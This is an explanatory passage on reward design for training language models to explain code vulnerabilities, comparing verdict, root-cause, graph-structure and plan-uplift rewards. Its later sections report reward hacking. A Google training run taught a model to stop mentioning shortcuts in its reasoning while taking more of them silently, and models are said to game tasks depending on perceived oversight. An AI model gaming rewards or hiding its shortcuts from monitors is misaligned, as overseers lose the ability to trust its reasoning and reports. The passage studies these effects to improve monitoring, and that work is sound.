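| Attempts | Advantage if the verdict earns the reward | Advantage if the root cause must also be right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 with the right verdict and cause | +1.00 | +2.65 |
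| 3 with the right verdict and wrong cause | +1.00 | −0.38 |
| 4 with the wrong verdict | −1.00 | −0.38 |

When the reward depends only on the verdict, three of the four attempts that training reinforces contain a false explanation. Requiring the model to name the right cause as well fixes this but makes success rarer. If the model doesn't name the cause in any of its eight attempts, they all get the same reward and it learns nothing from that function. Developers therefore usually start by training the model to imitate good examples, so that it succeeds at least occasionally.

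### Rewarding the right cause

*From SFT to RL* compares four rewards for vulnerability reports. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 15,594 samples of real-world C and C++ code, half vulnerable and half patched.

The researchers used scores for reasoning before reinforcement learning began. The larger model DeepSeek-R1 wrote eight analyses of each sample, and a model grader kept only those that were right about the vulnerability. The researchers also gave DeepSeek-R1 the answer and had it write an explanation to fit. Qwen3-4B did about three times as well after imitating the filtered analyses. Training on the explanations written to fit the answer led it to cite vulnerabilities that weren't in the code.

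Reinforcement learning followed, with one of these rewards:

| What the grader rewards | Result |
|---|---|
| The right verdict | The model ended up worse than before reinforcement learning |
| The right type of vulnerability | Performance fell sharply as the model learned to call nearly everything safe |
| The right root cause | Performance improved |
| The right type, location and explanation, scored separately | Performance improved faster |

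The main measure was how often the model named the root cause in the vulnerable version of a function and did not report that flaw in the patched version. The original Qwen3-4B did both in 7.5% of attempts, and imitation raised the figure to 15.0%. Reinforcement learning raised it to 18.9% with the root-cause reward and 21.1% with the reward that scored three things separately. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 got 21.6%. In 69% of attempts, even the best Qwen3-4B did not find the known flaw in either version of the function.

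This measure favours a model trained to name root causes, but that doesn't explain why rewarding verdicts made the model do worse on it than before.

The researchers attribute the collapse under the type reward to difficulty, since calling code safe is much easier than naming a vulnerability's type. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because naming the root cause is about as hard. The researchers checked 400 analyses by the original Qwen3-4B, and 138 correctly reported a vulnerability. Of those 138, 16 named the right type, about 15 named the right cause (according to the published percentages), and only about seven did both. A type reward would have reinforced about nine wrong explanations and penalised about eight right ones, which may be why training on it went so badly.

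The reward with three parts is

*R* = 0.4*T* + 0.2*L* + 0.4*E*.

*T* is 1 if the type is right and −1 if it is wrong. *L* (location) and *E* (explanation) can each be 0, 0.5 or 1. An analysis with the right type and location and a partly right explanation earns 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8. One with the right type but the wrong location and explanation still earns 0.4, so training could reinforce it if the other attempts in its group scored lower. The main drawback of this reward is that a model has to write a separate specification of the correct analysis for every sample.

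### Rewarding a complete argument

A root-cause reward ignores how the model reached the cause. Lu and colleagues, who had found that many correct verdicts came with the wrong cause, designed a training method called DAGVUL that also rewards the structure of the argument. The model has to use their format of numbered steps with citations, which forms a directed acyclic graph. For `last_index`, the graph might look like this:

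1. Fact: the loop checks positions from the front of the list.
2. Fact: `return i` is inside the loop and runs when an element matches.
3. Inference from steps 1 and 2: the function returns the first match.
4. Verdict from step 3: the function is buggy, because it should return the last match.

The reward has two parts:

*R* = *w*₁ × closed + *w*₂ × conclusion.

"Closed" is 1 if every line of reasoning that starts from a fact leads to a verdict. A program can check this. A graph with the extra fact "the list may be empty" would fail if no later step used that fact. "Conclusion" is 1 if DeepSeek-R1 judges that the final step agrees with the reference explanation. *w*₁ and *w*₂ are weights.

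Neither part of the reward checks whether each step is true. If step 1 were replaced with the false statement that the loop starts at position 1, the graph would still be closed and its conclusion right, so it would earn the full reward. Explanation A (the loop skips the last element) could also earn the reward for structure, but not the one for the conclusion.

Lu and colleagues first trained two models with about 8 billion parameters each to imitate 8,157 example graphs, then trained them further with reinforcement learning on 2,178 samples. They tested the models on 114 functions, half vulnerable and half patched. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B when the prompt didn't name the type of vulnerability. The counts are calculated from the published percentages. The last row leaves out one patched function for which the model gave no usable verdict.

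| Format | Training | Vulnerabilities explained correctly (of 57) | Patched functions wrongly reported (of 57) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain | None | 44 | 33 | 65.7 |
| Ordinary chain | Conclusion reward | 36 | 31 | 58.1 |
| Graph | Imitation only | 32 | 12 | 63.4 |
| Graph | Imitation, then conclusion reward | 33 | 12 | 64.7 |
| Graph | Imitation, then both rewards | 33 | 3 | 71.0 |

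Adding the structure reward didn't help the model explain more vulnerabilities, but it cut wrong reports on patched code from 12 to 3. Perhaps having to connect every fact to a verdict makes it harder for a model to report a vague suspicion. The conclusion reward barely helped the graphs. It made the ordinary chain worse in this combination of model and prompt but improved it in the other three.

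The benefit of the structure reward is less clear when the prompt names the type of vulnerability. With that prompt, Qwen3-8B scored 77.5 with both rewards and 75.5 without the structure reward. But Lu and colleagues exclude replies without a usable verdict, and the percentages behind the 77.5 imply that only 76 of the 114 replies counted. If the 14 vulnerable functions among the excluded replies were counted as failures, the score would be about 66. The other model, a version of Llama 3.1, scored higher with the structure reward under both prompts, by 1 and 6 points.

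That Llama model scored highest, at 78.9, compared with 76.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had no special training but saw similar examples in its prompt. Both explained 43 of the 57 vulnerabilities correctly, but the Llama model wrongly reported 9 patched functions as vulnerable and Claude reported 13. This is impressive for such a small model, though its lead comes from only four functions. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which can look up other code in the project, scored 78.5 and 81.4 without being told the type of vulnerability. The best trained model scored 71.0 with the same prompt.

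### Rewarding reasoning that helps another model

A good plan for a program should help someone write the program. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, built a reward on this idea. Their system, TraceLift, trains one model to write a plan. A second model, the executor, writes the program from the problem and the plan. The executor doesn't change during training, so any improvement must come from the plans.

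A rubric also scores each plan. To create training data for the grader, Han and colleagues took 6,000 problems in programming and mathematics, each with a good reasoning chain, and planted faults such as a missing edge case to make several worse versions. A language model scored the programming chains from 0 to 10 on five qualities:

- understanding of the task
- quality of the plan
- coherence of the steps
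- support for the final program
- leaving the finished code out of the plan

The last is needed because a planner could otherwise write the whole program itself. The researchers then trained a smaller grader to predict these scores without seeing the final program.

The reward for a plan combines the rubric score *q*, from 0 to 1, with the uplift *u*. The uplift is the executor's success rate with the plan minus its success rate without it, each estimated from three attempts. If *v* is 1 when the program passes its tests and 0 otherwise, then

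*R* = 0.5*v* + 0.5*qu*.

Suppose a plan has a rubric score of 0.8, and the executor succeeds in two of three attempts with it but only one of three without it. The uplift is 1/3, so the second term adds 0.5 × 0.8 × 1/3 ≈ 0.13. If the executor does equally well without the plan, the rubric score has no effect.

When a plan does harm, the formula penalizes it more if it is well reasoned. With an uplift of −1/3, a plan with a rubric score of 0.8 loses 0.13, but one with a score of 0.2 loses only 0.03. This may be sensible if persuasive bad plans are especially dangerous, but rubric scores aren't usually used to penalize better reasoning.

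The table shows the share of programs that passed their tests across four coding benchmarks, with Qwen2.5-7B as both planner and executor.

| Reward for the planner | Programs that passed |
|---|---|
| No training | 50.5% |
| Tests only | 52.3% |
| Tests and rubric score | 51.6% |
| Rubric score × uplift | 52.7% |
| Tests and rubric score × uplift | 54.9% |

The full reward also beat the tests-only reward on the two other models, by 2.0 and 2.4 percentage points. Plans for Qwen2.5-7B averaged 136 tokens with the full reward and 166 with the tests-only reward, so the improvement didn't come from encouraging longer plans.

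Adding the rubric score without the uplift seems to have produced a slightly worse planner than rewarding tests alone. Han and colleagues suggest that a coherent plan can score well but be too abstract for the executor to use. The difference is only 0.7 points, though. The full method's score fell by more than that, from 54.9% to 53.2%, when the researchers estimated the uplift from five attempts instead of three, which should make the estimate more accurate.

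A similar reward might work for bug reports. A second model could try to repair `last_index` with and without the explanation, and an explanation that wrongly placed the bug at the end of the loop would probably not help. But an accurate explanation would earn no extra reward if the second model could already repair the function without it.

### Writing for the grader

Training on a score rewards the model for satisfying the grader, which isn't always the same as reasoning well. One crude way to satisfy the grader without reasoning well is to call every function safe, but anyone who looked at the verdicts would notice. A model that learns to write explanations that only look right would be harder to catch.

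The choice of grader affects how well a reward for reasoning measures reasoning. *From SFT to RL* tested three possible graders on 400 analyses of vulnerable code. GPT-4.1 mini wrongly accepted 59 of them, mostly because they gave the right or nearly right type of vulnerability despite faulty reasoning. Using it for training would have turned the root-cause reward partly back into a reward for the type. GPT-OSS-120B, the grader chosen for training, made only one mistake.

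However, those analyses came from Qwen3-4B before this training. Training favours whatever the grader accepts, including what it accepts by mistake, so the grader's error rate could be higher on the trained model's output. To test for this, a different model, Qwen3.5-122B, also graded the trained model's analyses. It gave a main score of 20.9%, close to the original grader's 21.1%. This makes it unlikely that the trained model had merely learned one grader's quirks, but both graders could share a weakness. A human check of the trained model's explanations would be better evidence.

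TraceLift's results without the uplift also suggest that the planner may have exploited the rubric, but they don't establish it. Exploitation would show up as rising rubric scores alongside falling test results, and the comparison includes only the test results. Other research suggests that models can respond to how they are graded. According to *why do models task game*, an analysis of several recent models, whether DeepSeek V4 Pro games a task depends partly on its apparent beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and whether partial success earns points. Rubrics often give partial credit, but that analysis doesn't involve training on rubric scores.

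The clearest example of training that changed what a model wrote without improving what it did comes from Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of earning the reward without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the run as small and separate from any production model.

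During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a similar run where the thoughts were no longer visible, so the penalty on the reasoning is the likely cause.

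The 61% refers to the model's wording and doesn't mean that openly discussed shortcuts fell by that much. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silently, and the 26% rise is in the number of shortcuts, it would take 126 at the end, about 46 silently and 80 openly. The silent ones would have quadrupled, while the open ones fell by only about 10%. Someone searching the model's reasoning for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while its behaviour got worse.

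The problem may be worse for models that are good at controlling what they write in their reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) points out that Gemini models are better at this than OpenAI's, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro still has the highest score on a benchmark that measures it.

### Private chains and explanations for readers

Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The implications for rewarding accurate explanations of code are less clear.

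Google's run penalised a model for what its private reasoning revealed. The model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning them, and hiding them was evidently easier. With a root-cause reward, by contrast, an explanation that leaves out the cause doesn't match the reference and loses the reward. Google's result is therefore only weak evidence that rewarding accurate explanations teaches models to hide things.

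It is better evidence that a rewarded text can stop reflecting what the model does. A model trained on explanations of functions like `last_index` might learn to describe loops correctly while still basing its verdicts on a function's name or a comment, which would make its explanations accurate but unfaithful.

A model's private reasoning and its public explanation also aren't always separate. In DAGVUL, the graph is both the model's reasoning and the explanation a reader would see, so rewarding one rewards the other. Even when the two texts are separate, the same model writes both, so training on the explanation could also change the private reasoning.

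Developers could reduce this risk by letting the model reason freely and showing the grader only the explanation it writes for the reader. Google's comparison run gives some support for this, since mentions of shortcuts held steady when the grader couldn't see the model's thoughts. Developers would still need to check whether the private reasoning remained informative, for example by planting a hint and testing whether the model mentions it as often after training as before.
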